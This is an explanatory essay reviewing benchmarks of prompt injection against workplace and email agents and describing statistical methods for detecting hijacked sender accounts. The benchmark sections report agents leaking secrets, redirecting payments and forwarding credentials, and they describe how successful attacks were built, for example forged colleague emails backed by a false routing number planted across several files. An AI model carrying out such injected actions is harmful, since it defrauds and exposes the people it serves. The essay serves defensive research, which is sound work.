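Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CLAWSAFETY*, built five simulated workplaces: software engineering, finance, healthcare, law and DevOps (running a company's servers). Each had four or five colleagues, 50 to 60 files, an inbox and chat records. The attacker could place hostile content in one of three channels:

- a skill file, which the agent reads as an operating procedure
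- an email from a trusted colleague, mixed in with 14 to 20 legitimate ones
- a web page that the agent opens in the course of its work

There were eight cases for each channel in each workplace, 120 in total. Each case was a 64-turn conversation. In the first 45 turns, the user asked general questions and had the agent read the workspace files. The agent came across the hostile content in the next three turns, and in the rest the user asked for reports, email drafts and checklists. An attack counted as successful only if the agent completed the harmful action, for example by copying a secret into a draft or overwriting a trusted file. The test environment intercepted all outgoing actions.

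Wei and colleagues tested five models on OpenClaw, an agent framework (a program that connects a model to its tools). They also tested one of the models, Claude Sonnet 4.6, on the lightweight framework Nanobot and on NemoClaw, Nvidia's sandboxed version of OpenClaw. They ran every case three times on each of the seven combinations of model and framework, for a total of 2,520 runs.

| Model and framework | Skill file | Email | Web page |
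|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, OpenClaw | 55.0% | 45.0% | 20.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, OpenClaw | 72.5% | 55.0% | 37.5% |
| Kimi K2.5, OpenClaw | 77.5% | 60.0% | 45.0% |
| DeepSeek V3, OpenClaw | 82.5% | 67.5% | 52.5% |
| GPT-5.1, OpenClaw | 90.0% | 75.0% | 60.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, Nanobot | 50.0% | 62.5% | 33.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, NemoClaw | 58.3% | 58.3% | 20.8% |
| Average | 69.4% | 60.5% | 38.4% |

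On OpenClaw, every model was most vulnerable to skill files, then email, then web pages. The averages count Sonnet 4.6 three times, but this hardly affects the email average, which is also 60.5% for the five OpenClaw rows alone.

The framework made a large difference. The hostile emails succeeded against Sonnet 4.6 in 45% of cases on OpenClaw and 62.5% on Nanobot, so an owner can't judge an agent's risk from its model alone. The size of this effect is uncertain, because rates such as 58.3% and 33.3% don't equal a whole number of cases out of 40. Wei and colleagues probably counted the results for the two extra frameworks differently.

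How often the agents complied also depended on the harmful action requested. Averaged over all three channels, Sonnet 4.6 leaked data in 65% of the cases designed to cause a leak. It changed settings or redirected a payment or other delivery in 30% to 35% of cases, and it never forwarded credentials or destroyed files. GPT-5.1 leaked data in 93% of cases and forwarded credentials or destroyed files in 60% to 63%.

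### Named colleagues and job titles

In one of their smaller experiments, Wei and colleagues tested whether it matters that the agent recognises the sender. They used eight DevOps cases in which an attacker tries to extract data. Each case contained five honey tokens, fake secrets that make a leak easy to spot. In the normal version, the workspace files named each colleague, and the names matched the senders of the hostile emails. Sonnet 4.6 leaked all 40 tokens in this version. It leaked 19 when the researchers replaced every name with a job title and left the hostile content and the tokens unchanged.

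They conclude that the agent looks for the sender among the people in the workspace and trusts the email if there is a match. This check offers no protection against a compromised account. The benchmark's attacker forges a colleague's identity, but if an intruder sent an email from Ben's real mailbox, the sender would match Ana's files just as well.

The experiment is too small to show how strong the effect is. It used one model, and the 40 tokens are not independent, since an agent that copies a whole settings file into a report leaks all five tokens at once. Each workplace has only about three data-leak cases per channel, so most of the eight cases must have used skill files or web pages, which have no sender to recognise. Removing the names may have made the whole workspace less convincing or harder to follow. Because the agent leaked everything in the normal version, the figure could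 only fall. Replacing each name with a different name throughout the workspace would have been a useful control.

### Requests that fit the sender's job

In the finance workplace, an email from the treasurer asked for data as part of a routine cross-check, and Sonnet 4.6 supplied it. When an email from the chief financial officer, who outranks the treasurer, asked for summaries of configuration files, the agent either asked for clarification or left out the sensitive fields. Requests from junior staff were less successful, and those from automated system accounts were even less so.

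Wei and colleagues infer that the agent judges whether the named sender would plausibly make the request. The treasurer was responsible for the settlement and had an obvious reason to ask about it. But the officer's request was also broader, and Wei and colleagues found elsewhere in the benchmark that vague instructions failed even from senior sources, while precise ones succeeded. To separate the two explanations, they would have had to send the same request under both names.

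Either explanation puts Ana at risk if someone takes over Ben's account, because a payment request fits a bookkeeper's job and his old messages contain the details that would make it precise. Attackers also did better when they added to a task the agent was already doing than when they asked for a new one. An intruder in Ben's account can read the thread to learn what he and the agent are working on, which an outsider would have to guess.

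The agents also became easier to mislead as the conversation went on. In a sample of eight finance cases, the success rate of attacks on Sonnet 4.6 rose from 50% in a 10-turn conversation to 77.5% in a 64-turn conversation, and on GPT-5.1 from 75% to 95%. Most of the increase came in the first 40 turns. Wei and colleagues think that the agent picks up the team's habits and relationships as it works, which makes it more likely to follow instructions from sources the team trusts.

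### Comparing a claim with other records

A trusted name did not get every request through. When Wei and colleagues developed the email attacks, four designs failed before the fifth worked consistently:

1. Some emails asked openly for passwords or keys. The agent flagged them regardless of the sender.
2. Others used ordinary working language, but the false values in them contained suspicious words. The agent noticed and refused.
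3. An email from the treasurer, the most trusted sender, asked for a change with realistic values. The agent compared them with five other records, which agreed with each other and contradicted the email. It flagged the message as probable business email compromise, the type of fraud in which criminals use a colleague's email identity to redirect payments.
4. An email referred the agent to a file in which the attacker had already placed the false value. The agent found that this file disagreed with all the others and rejected it.
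5. The attacker put a false bank routing number in two sets of meeting notes, an audit trail, a list of payees and a casual reminder email. All five agreed, and the agent accepted the number.

The third result is encouraging. In Barracuda's staged fraud, a human finance team acted on a very similar request, but the agent here caught it by comparing the lone claim with everything else it could find in other files.

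The fifth design doesn't fit the benchmark's rules, which give the attacker exactly one channel. Four of the five records were files in the victim's workspace, which someone who controls only the treasurer's mailbox can't edit. The success rate for email therefore partly reflects a stronger attacker than the one Wei and colleagues define.

Sonnet 4.6 on OpenClaw fell for 18 of the 40 email cases (45%), but the rate could be lower for an attacker who has only a mailbox and can't plant files. Each workplace has one or two email cases that try to redirect a payment or other delivery, for a total of between five and ten. If there were ten, and all of them relied on planted files and succeeded, 8 successes would remain among the other 30 cases, a rate of 27%. The rate could be lower still if other kinds of email case also used planted files.

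Some real intruders could plant files, because a stolen work account often gives access to shared folders as well as a mailbox. A patient attacker could edit several documents weeks before sending the email. But if Ben works for another company and can only email Ana, her files are still a sound basis for comparison.

The comparison works only when other records exist. Earlier invoices can reveal a changed account number for an old supplier, but a new supplier has no earlier invoices to compare. Similarly, if a message in Ben's name asks for a list of customers, nothing in the files contradicts it, even if Ben never asked for the list.

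None of ClawSafety's 120 cases gave the agent a record of how the sender normally behaves. The inbox held 14 to 20 legitimate emails and there were four or five colleagues, so each would have written about three to five. The agent could judge whether a request suited a treasurer, but it couldn't tell whether this particular treasurer usually made such requests. ClawSafety therefore doesn't test whether an agent with Ben's 400 earlier messages would do better.

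### False statements and familiar recipients

Three DevOps cases compared instructions with false statements, using web pages rather than emails. The pages had the same styling and target data. Two told the agent to update a record. Sonnet 4.6 cross-checked the claims and refused both times, although in one case it quoted the attacker's value in its warning, which Wei and colleagues counted as a partial failure. The third page only stated that two records didn't match. Sonnet 4.6 accepted this and put the invented value into a report for a vice president.

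Wei and colleagues conclude that orders, but not statements, trigger the model's defences. One successful case is weak evidence for a general rule, but it is consistent with the risk that a known correspondent, such as Ana's supplier, does harm without giving the agent an order.

Sonnet 4.6 also refused to send data to any address outside the workspace's established contacts, and no instruction or claim of urgency changed this during development. This rule works well against a stranger, but an intruder who is reading Ben's mail can ask the agent to send the data in a reply to Ben.

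This also affects how to interpret the benchmark's data leaks. The benchmark counted a leak when a secret appeared in something the agent wrote, such as a draft to a colleague. If the attacker had only forged the colleague's address, the draft would go to the real colleague, who might wonder why it had come. An attacker with access to the colleague's mailbox would see the secret, so leaks of this kind fit a compromised account better than the forged sender the benchmark specifies.

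### Emails from a stranger

In *Your Mailbox Is Mine*, Wu, Nan and colleagues (2025) tested email agents against a weaker attacker, who knows only the victim's address and can only send mail to it. In their model, an email agent chooses each action based on the developer's instructions, the user's request, the mailbox content it has retrieved, and the tools it can use. It first uses these to infer the mailbox's state, then picks an action that suits that state.

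Ordinary injections tell the agent to abandon its task, so they directly conflict with the developer's instructions and the user's request. In tests by Wu and colleagues, these injections succeeded only 4.58% to 8.13% of the time. The researchers' own attack uses an email that imitates a technical notice, leading the agent to infer that the mailbox has a fault and that the harmful action will repair it. This attack succeeded in 353 of 480 controlled trials (73.54%).

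They then tried the attack on 63 real email applications, in 870 combinations of application, model and email service. They judged success from visible effects, since they couldn't see inside the applications. The attack hijacked all 63, and the first success took fewer than two attempts on average. Of the 67 vendors they notified, 22 formally acknowledged the risk. The findings have received 16 entries in CVE, the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities.

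Wu and colleagues found that most general-purpose defences did little to stop the attack, but checking the actual state of the mailbox before the agent acted blocked it effectively. Sonnet 4.6 got the same kind of protection from comparing the treasurer's email with other files. In both cases the agent rejected a false claim by consulting a source that the attacker didn't control.

The two studies found different responses to email from strangers. Wei and colleagues report that Sonnet 4.6 always rejected email from unknown addresses and treated automated notices as suspicious, but the agents in *Your Mailbox Is Mine* acted on fake notices from an outsider. The most likely reasons are that the studies used different models and frameworks, and that the attack in *Your Mailbox Is Mine* was disguised as mailbox maintenance rather than a request from a person. The attack success rates in the two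 studies can't be compared because they used different attacks and tested for success differently.

An allowlist of trusted senders would have dropped every email in the *Your Mailbox Is Mine* tests, since the attacker wasn't on it. The results are still relevant because someone who broke into a known correspondent's mailbox could send the same text and get past the list. Wu and colleagues did not test whether a familiar address would have raised the attack's success rate further.

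### Injection results for newer models

All the models in ClawSafety now have stronger successors, whose developers report much lower success rates for injected instructions in their system cards, the safety reports published with new models. Anthropic and OpenAI both use a benchmark from Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems by attacking them. The benchmark measures indirect prompt injection, in which an agent working for someone else reads content that contains hostile instructions.

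Anthropic published the system card for Claude Opus 5, the predecessor of Opus 5.5, in July 2026. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) quotes the card's Gray Swan results. A single prompt injection attempt against Opus 5 succeeded 0.2% of the time, and an attacker with 15 attempts succeeded at least once in 2.0% of cases. The figures for Opus 4.8 were 0.5% and 5.5%. Against Muse Spark, the most resistant model from another developer, attackers succeeded within 15 attempts in 16.5% of cases.

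If each attempt had an independent 0.2% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 15 attempts would be about 3% (1 − 0.998¹⁵). The measured rate is lower, at 2.0%, which suggests that successes cluster in scenarios where the model is weak and that repeated attempts elsewhere gain the attacker little.

The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no prompt injections succeeded against Opus 5 in 129 test scenarios for browser agents. This is strong evidence about web pages, the channel in which Sonnet 4.6 was already hardest to fool in ClawSafety.

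OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a Gray Swan attack success rate of 8.5% within 15 attempts for Astra, compared with 27.0% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. The test used 1,810 selected attacks on agents doing coding, computer use and other work with tools. Anthropic's card gives GPT-5.6 Sol 20.0% rather than 27.0%, so the two companies' tests can't have been identical. Only scores from the same card can be safely compared, so these results don't show that Astra is four times as vulnerable as Opus 5.

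OpenAI also attacks its models with GPT-Red, an automated attacker it uses in training. Astra resisted 99.79% of GPT-Red's indirect injections, up from 96.23%. Because Astra trained against the same kind of attacker, this figure probably overstates its robustness more than the Gray Swan figure does.

### Trusted senders in the system cards

The Gray Swan tests put instructions in untrusted content, so they don't measure what a model does when the same words come from a person it has reason to trust. Anthropic groups its injection results by the setting the agent works in, such as coding or computer use, not by who sent the text. When VentureBeat compared developers around the release of Opus 4.8, it counted four such settings for Anthropic and one for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, and found no published injection tests for Google's Gemini 3 models.

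OpenAI came closer to testing trusted senders in an appendix it added to the Astra card on 29 September 2026. The appendix covers dots, always-on agents that run on Astra and work across email, text messages and Slack. OpenAI had GPT-Red write attack emails with realistic sender identities to try to make a dot disclose private information, forward mail or divert payments. GPT-Red had information about the dot's tools and the rules for when the dot must ask the user to confirm an action.

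In the first version of the test, each dot received 500 emails, 166 of them attacks. OpenAI ran this version 100 times and recorded no successes among 16,600 attack emails. In the second version, GPT-Red kept improving one email based on what the dot did, and had no success in 2,638 attempts. In the runs OpenAI inspected, the dots commonly flagged suspicious requests, held back the risky action and notified or asked the user.

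These results are impressive, but the emails within a run are not independent, so it is safer to count runs than emails. No attack succeeded in 100 runs, but at 95% confidence, the true chance that an inbox like this contains at least one successful attack could still be as high as about 3%.

Human testers also attacked the dots, often by impersonating coworkers. The dots resisted hidden instructions and hostile attachments, and generally did not send data to outside domains. Early tests found weaknesses in how the dots handled sensitive disclosures and asked for confirmation, so OpenAI changed the confirmation rules. It acknowledges that vulnerabilities remain, although the attacks typically needed a lot of preparation and either a very permissive user or advanced techniques. OpenAI gives no success rate for this part of the testing.

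The same system card includes a test with messages from other agents. OpenAI filled a simulated message board with instructions to act improperly and made it accessible to an agent that had a browsing task. GPT-5.6 Sol followed the instructions in 52% of runs and Astra in none. The messages appeared to come from unfamiliar agents, so the test gives little evidence of how a model would respond to a message from a known contact's agent.

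A sender can look realistic without being authorised to instruct the agent. OpenAI counted an attack as successful when the dot did something unauthorised, and it does not describe a test in which the apparent sender had standing permission to order the action. Ben has that permission, so a test that scores only unauthorised actions would not count a payment an intruder requested through his account as a successful attack.

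## Building a profile of a sender and scoring a new message

Ben has sent Ana's agent 400 messages. The allowlist check doesn't use this history, but a monitoring program can build a sender profile from it, a statistical record of what Ben asks for, when, from where and in what style. The program can then give each new message an anomaly score, which measures how unlikely the message is under that profile.

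The program handles every message in the same way:

1. It records the message, the time, and whatever the platform reveals about the device and connection.
2. It extracts features, such as the hour, the length and the type of request.
3. It fits the profile to the sender's earlier messages, either by counting or by training a classifier.
4. It scores the new message against the profile before the agent acts.
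5. It adds the result to a running total for the account, so that several slightly odd messages can raise an alarm together.

Researchers developed most of these methods for website logins and for email between people. Compared with a website, an agent has less information about how a sender signed in but more about what the sender wants done.

### Sign-in and device

Many websites use risk-based authentication. They compare each login with the user's earlier ones and ask for extra proof, such as a code sent by email, if the new login looks unusual. The comparison typically uses the network (IP) address, the browser and operating system, and the time of login. Wiefling, Jørgensen and colleagues studied the method in *Pump Up Password Security!* (2022), using 31.3 million login attempts by 3.3 million users of a service run by the telecoms company Telenor.

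A detector that only looks for exact matches treats every new network address alike. *Who Are You?* (Freeman, Jain and colleagues, 2016) develops a more gradual measure and tests it on LinkedIn logins. Each address belongs to an internet provider and each provider to a country, so a new address from a familiar provider should be less surprising than one from a provider new to the user. In the paper's worked example, nine logins came from nine different addresses, three of them through provider A and one through provider B. The program allows for one unseen address at each provider, so a new address at A has a probability of 3/9 × 1/4 = 1/12, and a new one at B has a probability of 1/9 × 1/2 = 1/18.

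Most of this data stays with Ben's mail provider or employer. Ana's agent can still learn a little from email headers, which record the servers that handled a message and the authentication results. Panacea, a research system that detects scam messages and has bots reply to the scammers, uses headers as a kind of fingerprint of the sender (Dalton, Aghaei and colleagues, 2020, *The Panacea Threat Intelligence and Active Defense Platform*).

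### Timing and recipients

*That Ain't You* (Stringhini and Thonnard, 2014) introduced IdentityMailer, which checks an employee's outgoing email against their habits. It has a yes-or-no feature for each hour of the day and each day of the week, and others for the addresses and domains the employee writes to.

The hour at which a message is sent is weak evidence of who sent it. In *Detecting and Characterizing Lateral Phishing at Scale*, Ho, Cidon and colleagues (2019) examined phishing emails that attackers had sent from 154 hijacked employee accounts and found that over 80% of the attacks took place during the account's normal working hours. Suppose Ben sends 95% of his messages in working hours and intruders send 80% of theirs then. An intruder's message is four times as likely as Ben's to be sent outside those hours (20% against 5%), so a message at night raises suspicion. But an intruder's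 message is almost as likely as Ben's to be sent during working hours, so a message at noon barely lowers it.

Recipients were more useful in that study. In the training data, 95% of the hijacked accounts had sent phishing emails to at least 25 people. The detector counts a message's recipients and compares them with the groups of people who received the organisation's emails in the previous month. It measures the overlap with Jaccard similarity, the number of people in both groups divided by the number in either. If Ben normally writes to Ana and her deputy, a message to both of them and two strangers has a similarity of 2/4, or 0.5.

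These features are suited to detecting an attacker who is trying to phish many people, but an intruder who wants one payment from Ana's agent needs to write only to that agent.

### Writing style

IdentityMailer has 344 features for function words and phrases, such as "although" and "on behalf of", which some people use more often than others, whatever the topic. Other features measure punctuation, capital letters, list formats and vocabulary richness.

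Stringhini and Thonnard point out that methods for identifying authors rely on texts of about 250 words or more, and many emails are much shorter. IdentityMailer therefore combines writing style with timing and recipients. The problem is worse for an agent, because a typical instruction may be a single line such as "Please pay the attached", which contains almost nothing that could distinguish Ben from an intruder.

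Forwarded text also distorts a style score for the whole message. Panacea separates the greeting, body and signature of an email and removes quoted text before looking for requests. A profiler for Ana's agent should score Ben's own words separately from anything he forwards. It should still keep the forwarded text, because that is where the malicious instruction would be if Ben unknowingly passed one on.

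### The action requested

Panacea's "ask detection" reduces a message to an action and its object, so "Click here" becomes the action "click" with the object "here". It parses each sentence and looks up the verb in a list drawn from suspected scam emails that the team had collected. It sorts requests into those to give something and those to perform something, and it assigns little or no confidence to past-tense verbs, since a sentence like "I sent you the form" is not a request.

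An email filter has to guess in this way because it never finds out what the human recipient did. An LLM agent has to turn a message into a tool call before it can act, and the tool call states the request precisely. Ben's "please pay the attached" might become:

| Field | Value |
|---|---|
| Action | Pay |
| Object | Keller invoice 1182 |
| Amount | €2,400 |
| Destination | Account ending in 7731 |

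The program can therefore count exactly what each sender has asked the agent to do, which makes this group of features specific to agents. It is also the hardest group for an intruder to imitate, because an intruder can copy Ben's greeting and write at ten in the morning but must at some point ask for what they want. These features are weakest when the intruder makes a request that Ben makes every week, such as paying an invoice, because only the destination of the payment reveals the intruder.

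The record should come from the tool call the agent is about to make. If it instead comes from the model's summary of the request, an injected instruction could also influence that summary, and the profile would then record a harmless request while the agent carried out a harmful one.

The right level of detail depends on the field. If the program records only "payment", it will miss a change of destination, but if it treats every account number as a separate type, each new supplier will look like an attack. The grading that Freeman and colleagues use for network addresses could work here too. An unfamiliar account at a known supplier's bank would be less surprising than one in a country where Ana has never paid anyone.

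### How surprising a request is

The simplest estimate of how often Ben makes a certain request is the number of times he has made it divided by the number of his messages. For a request he has never made this gives zero, which would mean that he never could make it. The usual solution is to mix his own record with the rate among all senders:

p(a|s) = (n_sa + α·q_a) / (N_s + α)

Here n_sa is the number of times sender s has made a request of type a, N_s is the sender's total number of messages, and q_a is the rate of such requests across all senders. The constant α sets the weight of that general rate, as if the program had seen α extra messages from an average sender. A model called the Dirichlet process gives a prediction of the same form, and *Bayesian Models Applied to Cyber Security Anomaly Detection Problems* (2020) describes its use for computer networks.

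The surprise of a request is −log₂ p, measured in bits. Each extra bit means that the request is half as likely. Suppose that α is 10 and that 1% of messages from all senders ask for a change of bank details (q_a = 0.01). The surprise of this request is then:

| Sender | Messages so far | Earlier requests of this type | Probability | Surprise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ben | 400 | 0 | 0.1/410 = 1 in 4,100 | 12.0 bits |
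| Recent sender | 5 | 0 | 0.1/15 = 1 in 150 | 7.2 bits |
| Brand-new sender | 0 | 0 | 0.1/10 = 1 in 100 | 6.6 bits |
| Sender who handles bank details | 400 | 4 | 4.1/410 = 1 in 100 | 6.6 bits |

Ben and the recent sender make the same request, which neither has made before. The request is 27 times less likely from Ben than from the recent sender, because Ben has had 400 opportunities to make it and never did. The brand-new sender and the sender who handles bank details get the same score for different reasons. The program has no history for the brand-new sender, but it has plenty of evidence that the request is normal for the other. An alert should therefore show the length of the sender's history along with the score.

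Ben's score depends on α. With α = 100, it falls to 9.0 bits, because the general rate counts for as much as 100 messages. With α = 1, it rises to 15.3 bits. The developer can try several values of α and keep the one that gives the highest probability to later, genuine messages. Freeman and colleagues similarly use held-out logins to decide how much weight to give the address, the provider and the country.

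### Rare requests and likely attacks

Genuine senders often do rare things. Suppose there are 50 types of request that Ben has never made, each with a general rate of 1%. Any one of them would score 12.0 bits, the same as the change of bank details. Their combined probability is 50 × 0.1/410, so about one in 82 of Ben's genuine messages would get this score.

One correction is to add up the probabilities of all outcomes no more likely than the one observed. The sum is a p-value. In this example it is 1 in 82 instead of 1 in 4,100, which is a fairer measure of how odd the message is. *Bayesian Models Applied to Cyber Security Anomaly Detection Problems* describes a system by Heard and Rubin-Delanchy that calculates a p-value for every connection between computers. The system takes the smallest p-value for each pair of computers, combines these into one score for each source computer, and ranks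 the source computers by that score.

But a p-value only measures rarity. Ben's first request for a restaurant booking and his first request to change bank details have the same p-value, although an intruder would be far more interested in the bank details. The likelihood ratio takes this into account:

likelihood ratio = p(message | account hijacked) / p(message | sender genuine)

Suppose that one in five messages from an intruder to a payment agent asks for a change of bank details, and one in 5,000 asks for a restaurant booking. For Ben, the ratio is 0.2 ÷ (1/4,100) = 820 for the bank details and 0.0002 ÷ (1/4,100) = 0.82 for the restaurant. The bank request is strong evidence that his account has been hijacked, while the restaurant request is slight evidence that Ben wrote it. For the sender with five messages, the bank request has a ratio of only 30.

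The Neyman–Pearson lemma states that, when both probabilities are known, no test catches more attacks than a likelihood ratio test with the same false-positive rate (the share of legitimate messages flagged). In practice both probabilities are estimates, and the estimate for hijacked accounts is usually poor because few organisations have many examples of attacks.

Freeman and colleagues deal with the shortage of examples by assuming that an intruder's features don't depend on whose account it is. The version of their model that Wiefling and colleagues tested also uses a feature's frequency among all users in place of its frequency among attackers. In effect, it compares how well a login fits this user with how well it fits a user picked at random. That is reasonable for network addresses, since an attacker's computer could be almost anywhere.

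It works badly for requests. If q_a stands in for the intruder's rate, the ratio for a request that Ben has never made is

q_a ÷ [α·q_a / (N_s + α)] = (N_s + α) / α = 410/10 = 41

The general rate cancels out, so the requests for bank details and a restaurant booking both score 41. A scoring program therefore needs its own estimate of what intruders ask for.

Attacks on people may be a poor guide to what an intruder will ask an agent to do. Of the 1,902 phishing emails that Ho, Cidon and colleagues collected, 1,862 had a malicious link, and the other 40 had a fake wire transfer or a malicious attachment. A profile of attackers built from these emails would make payment fraud look unusual, but an intruder who can get an agent to pay directly doesn't need a link. The developer can start with a rough estimate for each consequential action (one that is costly or hard to undo) and correct it as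 real cases come in. If the true rate for bank details is 2% rather than 20%, the ratio drops from 820 to 82, which is still strong evidence.

Hijacked messages are so rare that a large ratio does not mean the account is probably hijacked. Wiefling and colleagues allow for this with a second factor, which compares how likely the account is to be attacked with how often its real owner logs in. They found that data on past attacks should be used with caution or not at all to estimate the likelihood of attack, so it may be safest to treat all accounts as equally likely targets.

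### Several features in one message

If the features of a message were independent, a detector could multiply their likelihood ratios or add the logarithms. For example, if a bank request had a ratio of 820 (9.7 bits) and arrival at night had a ratio of 4 (2 bits), a bank request that arrived at night would score 11.7 bits.

In practice, features are correlated. When Ben buys a new phone, his device, app version and network may all change on the same day, and he may write shorter messages because he is typing on a phone. Adding four separate scores treats these changes as independent and counts one harmless event four times. Freeman and colleagues also assumed independence. They acknowledged that a phone's browser tends to appear on a phone company's network, but found that browser and network still complemented each other. An organisation with enough confirmed attacks can use logistic regression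 to learn a weight for each feature, which reduces the double counting.

IdentityMailer uses classifiers instead of explicit probabilities. It trains one for each employee to separate that person's emails from an equal number by other people, inside and outside the company. A habit that all colleagues share, such as never writing on Sundays, gets little weight because it doesn't help tell them apart. The training needs no examples of attacks, but it does need a lot of mail from the person, so IdentityMailer runs where mail leaves the company. A receiving server gets only part of what someone writes. Ana's agent is on the receiving side and has only the 400 messages that Ben sent to it, which are a limited sample of his writing style but include every request he has made to the agent.

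### Adding up small deviations

An intruder may not ask for the payment straight away. They might first ask which invoices are due, then who approves new suppliers, and none of these messages would be alarming alone. A running sum can detect the pattern:

S_t = max(0, S_(t−1) + log ratio of message t)

Statisticians call this a cumulative sum, or CUSUM. If the estimates are sound, the average log ratio is negative while Ben is writing and positive while an intruder is, so the sum stays near zero for as long as the account is in the right hands and climbs after a takeover. In this example, the logs are in bits and the program raises an alert at 7:

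| Message from Ben's account | Log ratio | Running sum |
|---|---|---|
| Pay a regular supplier | −2.0 | 0 |
| List the invoices due this week, sent late at night | +1.5 | 1.5 |
| Give the name of the person who approves new suppliers | +2.5 | 4.0 |
| Pay a regular supplier | −2.0 | 2.0 |
| Explain when the agent asks for confirmation | +3.0 | 5.0 |
| Add a new payee | +3.5 | 8.5 |

No single message scores close to 7 bits, but the sum passes 7 bits with the last message. The zero in the formula keeps the sum from becoming negative. Without it, 400 ordinary messages at −2 bits each would bring Ben's sum to −800, and an intruder could misbehave for months before it became positive.

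The fourth message in the table came from the real Ben, who was still using the account while an intruder used it from a linked device. His message lowered the sum by 2 bits and could have delayed the alert. If the platform shows the agent which device sent each message, the program should keep a sum for each device as well as one for the whole account.

*Bayesian Models Applied to Cyber Security Anomaly Detection Problems* describes a test of a similar method, the Shiryaev–Roberts procedure, on data from a real attack that flooded a network with traffic. The researchers weakened the attack in the data until it raised the average packet rate by only 2%, about half the normal spread of the readings, which made it invisible on a graph. The procedure detected the attack 22 seconds after it began, but also raised two false alarms. Network traffic can be measured continuously, but Ben may write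 to the agent only twice a day, so collecting the same number of readings from his messages could take weeks.

A program should raise an alert if either the latest message's score or the running sum is too high. It can't rely on the sum alone, since one email from the CEO's mailbox was enough to redirect the money in Barracuda's staged fraud.

### Directed Anomaly Scoring

A detector can also rank events without estimating probabilities. In *Detecting Credential Spearphishing Attacks in Enterprise Settings*, Ho, Sharma and colleagues (2017) studied 370 million emails from Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory. These included fewer than ten known cases of spearphishing (phishing aimed at chosen people), far too few to train a classifier. Their method, Directed Anomaly Scoring (DAS), requires only specifying whether higher or lower values of each feature are more suspicious. For example, a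 login from a city is always more suspicious when there have been fewer earlier logins from that city.

The score of an event is the number of other events that it equals or exceeds in suspicion on every feature. The program sorts the events by score and passes the top ones to the security team, as many as the team has time to check. Here is how it would rank four requests to Ana's agent on two features:

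| Request | Earlier requests of this type | Days since the device first appeared | DAS score |
|---|---|---|---|
| New type of request from a new device | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| New type of request from an old device | 0 | 300 | 1 |
| Usual request from a new device | 60 | 0 | 1 |
| Usual request from an old device | 60 | 300 | 0 |

The new request from a new device is at least as suspicious as the other three on both counts. Each of the two middle rows outranks only the bottom one. A new phone or a new kind of request is therefore a little suspicious by itself, but a message with both ranks first.

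For emails from hijacked accounts, the laboratory's detector checked whether the sender had logged in from a new network address. If so, it counted how many employees had ever logged in from the city of that address and how many times this sender had. Two more features were the number of times employees had visited the domain linked in the email and the time since the first visit.

Ordinary anomaly detectors did worse on the same features, partly because they flag both unusually high and unusually low values. One flagged people who had logged in from towns near the laboratory, because exceptionally many of their colleagues had done the same. It also flagged remote workers who lived where no colleague did, although they had logged in from home many times. DAS gives both groups low scores.

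Security teams can't wait for a monthly ranking, so the detector also works in real time. Each night it ranks the past month's events and saves the most suspicious ones, keeping 30 times as many as the number of alerts the team accepts per day. During the day it raises an alert when a new event is at least as suspicious, on every feature, as at least one saved event.

The method's weakness is also that it requires an attack to look suspicious on every feature. If malware on Ben's usual laptop asks for a change of bank details, the request scores only 1 because the device is 300 days old. Ho, Sharma and colleagues suggest a variant in which an event need only be more suspicious on some minimum number of features. For an agent, a separate ranking on the request features alone would also make sense, so that a familiar device can't lower the rank of an unfamiliar request.

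### Senders with little history

Many senders have little history. About 40% of the sender names in the Berkeley data appeared on just one email, and over 60% on three or fewer. The average user of the Telenor service had only four recorded values for each feature, which Wiefling and colleagues found was too few for most of the machine-learning methods they tried. Those methods rated almost every login as high risk unless all its features matched earlier ones. Freeman and colleagues left accounts with no login history out of their test, and note that a service could treat any login after a long dormant period as suspicious.

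Ho, Sharma and colleagues measured how much history their detector needed. Three months of data worked as well as six, with a median of seven alerts a day. With one month, the median rose to 18 and the detector missed an attack it had previously caught. This happened because too many events had the lowest possible feature values, and DAS couldn't distinguish between them.

A profiler can partly make up for a new sender's lack of history by using data from the sender's peers. *Bayesian Models Applied to Cyber Security Anomaly Detection Problems* describes a model by Turcotte and colleagues for the number of times each user logs in to each machine. The model gives every user and machine a set of hidden traits, which might correspond to a department or a job, and predicts more logins when a user's traits match a machine's. The profiler can then compare a new employee's behavior with the habits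 of people in similar roles.

In the surprise formula, this means replacing the general rate q_a with the rate in the sender's peer group. Suppose bookkeepers ask for a change of bank details in 5% of their messages and engineers in 0.1%. With α = 10 and five earlier messages, the surprise is 4.9 bits for a new bookkeeper and 10.6 bits for a new engineer.

This makes the scores more accurate on average, but it is most lenient towards people with access to money, whose accounts are also the most attractive to steal. Ana may have only one bookkeeper, so the bookkeeper would have no peer group. A company that supplies agents to many customers could calculate the rates across all of them, but it would need access to their data. A new sender's first consequential requests will be hard to judge either way, and the agent should confirm them with someone.

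### New phones, new jobs and travel

Genuine senders change their habits. At the Berkeley laboratory, 52% of the sender names that appeared on more than 100 emails had been used with at least two addresses. Over a million emails came from an address not previously seen with the sender's name, for ordinary reasons such as someone using a personal account or two people having the same name.

When Ben gets a new phone, his device changes but his requests usually don't. When he travels, his location changes, and perhaps the hours when he sends messages. A program that scores these features separately can detect that he is asking for the same things as before. A new browser version reaches many people at once, and Wiefling and colleagues found that methods handled such updates badly if they couldn't compare a user's record with everyone else's.

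A new job is harder to handle because the requests themselves change. If Ben becomes head of purchasing, half of his requests may be new, and the program will keep raising alerts if it compares them with his old profile. Someone other than Ben should tell the agent about the new role, since an intruder using his account could claim he has one. The program can then compare him with a different peer group.

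To follow gradual changes, the program can give older messages less weight, as Freeman and colleagues suggest. If a message's weight halves with every 100 newer messages, Ben's 400 messages count as about 136. A request to change bank details then scores 10.5 bits instead of 12.0. The profile adapts faster but loses some of the evidence that Ben never makes such requests.

Updating a profile risks adding an intruder's messages to it. IdentityMailer adds a flagged email to the profile only after the employee proves their identity, for example with a code sent to their phone. Ana's agent could likewise keep any flagged message out of Ben's profile until someone confirms that Ben sent it.

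### Devices, services and other agents

The same formulas work for a sender that isn't a person. Heard and Rubin-Delanchy ranked computers by their connections, without considering who used them.

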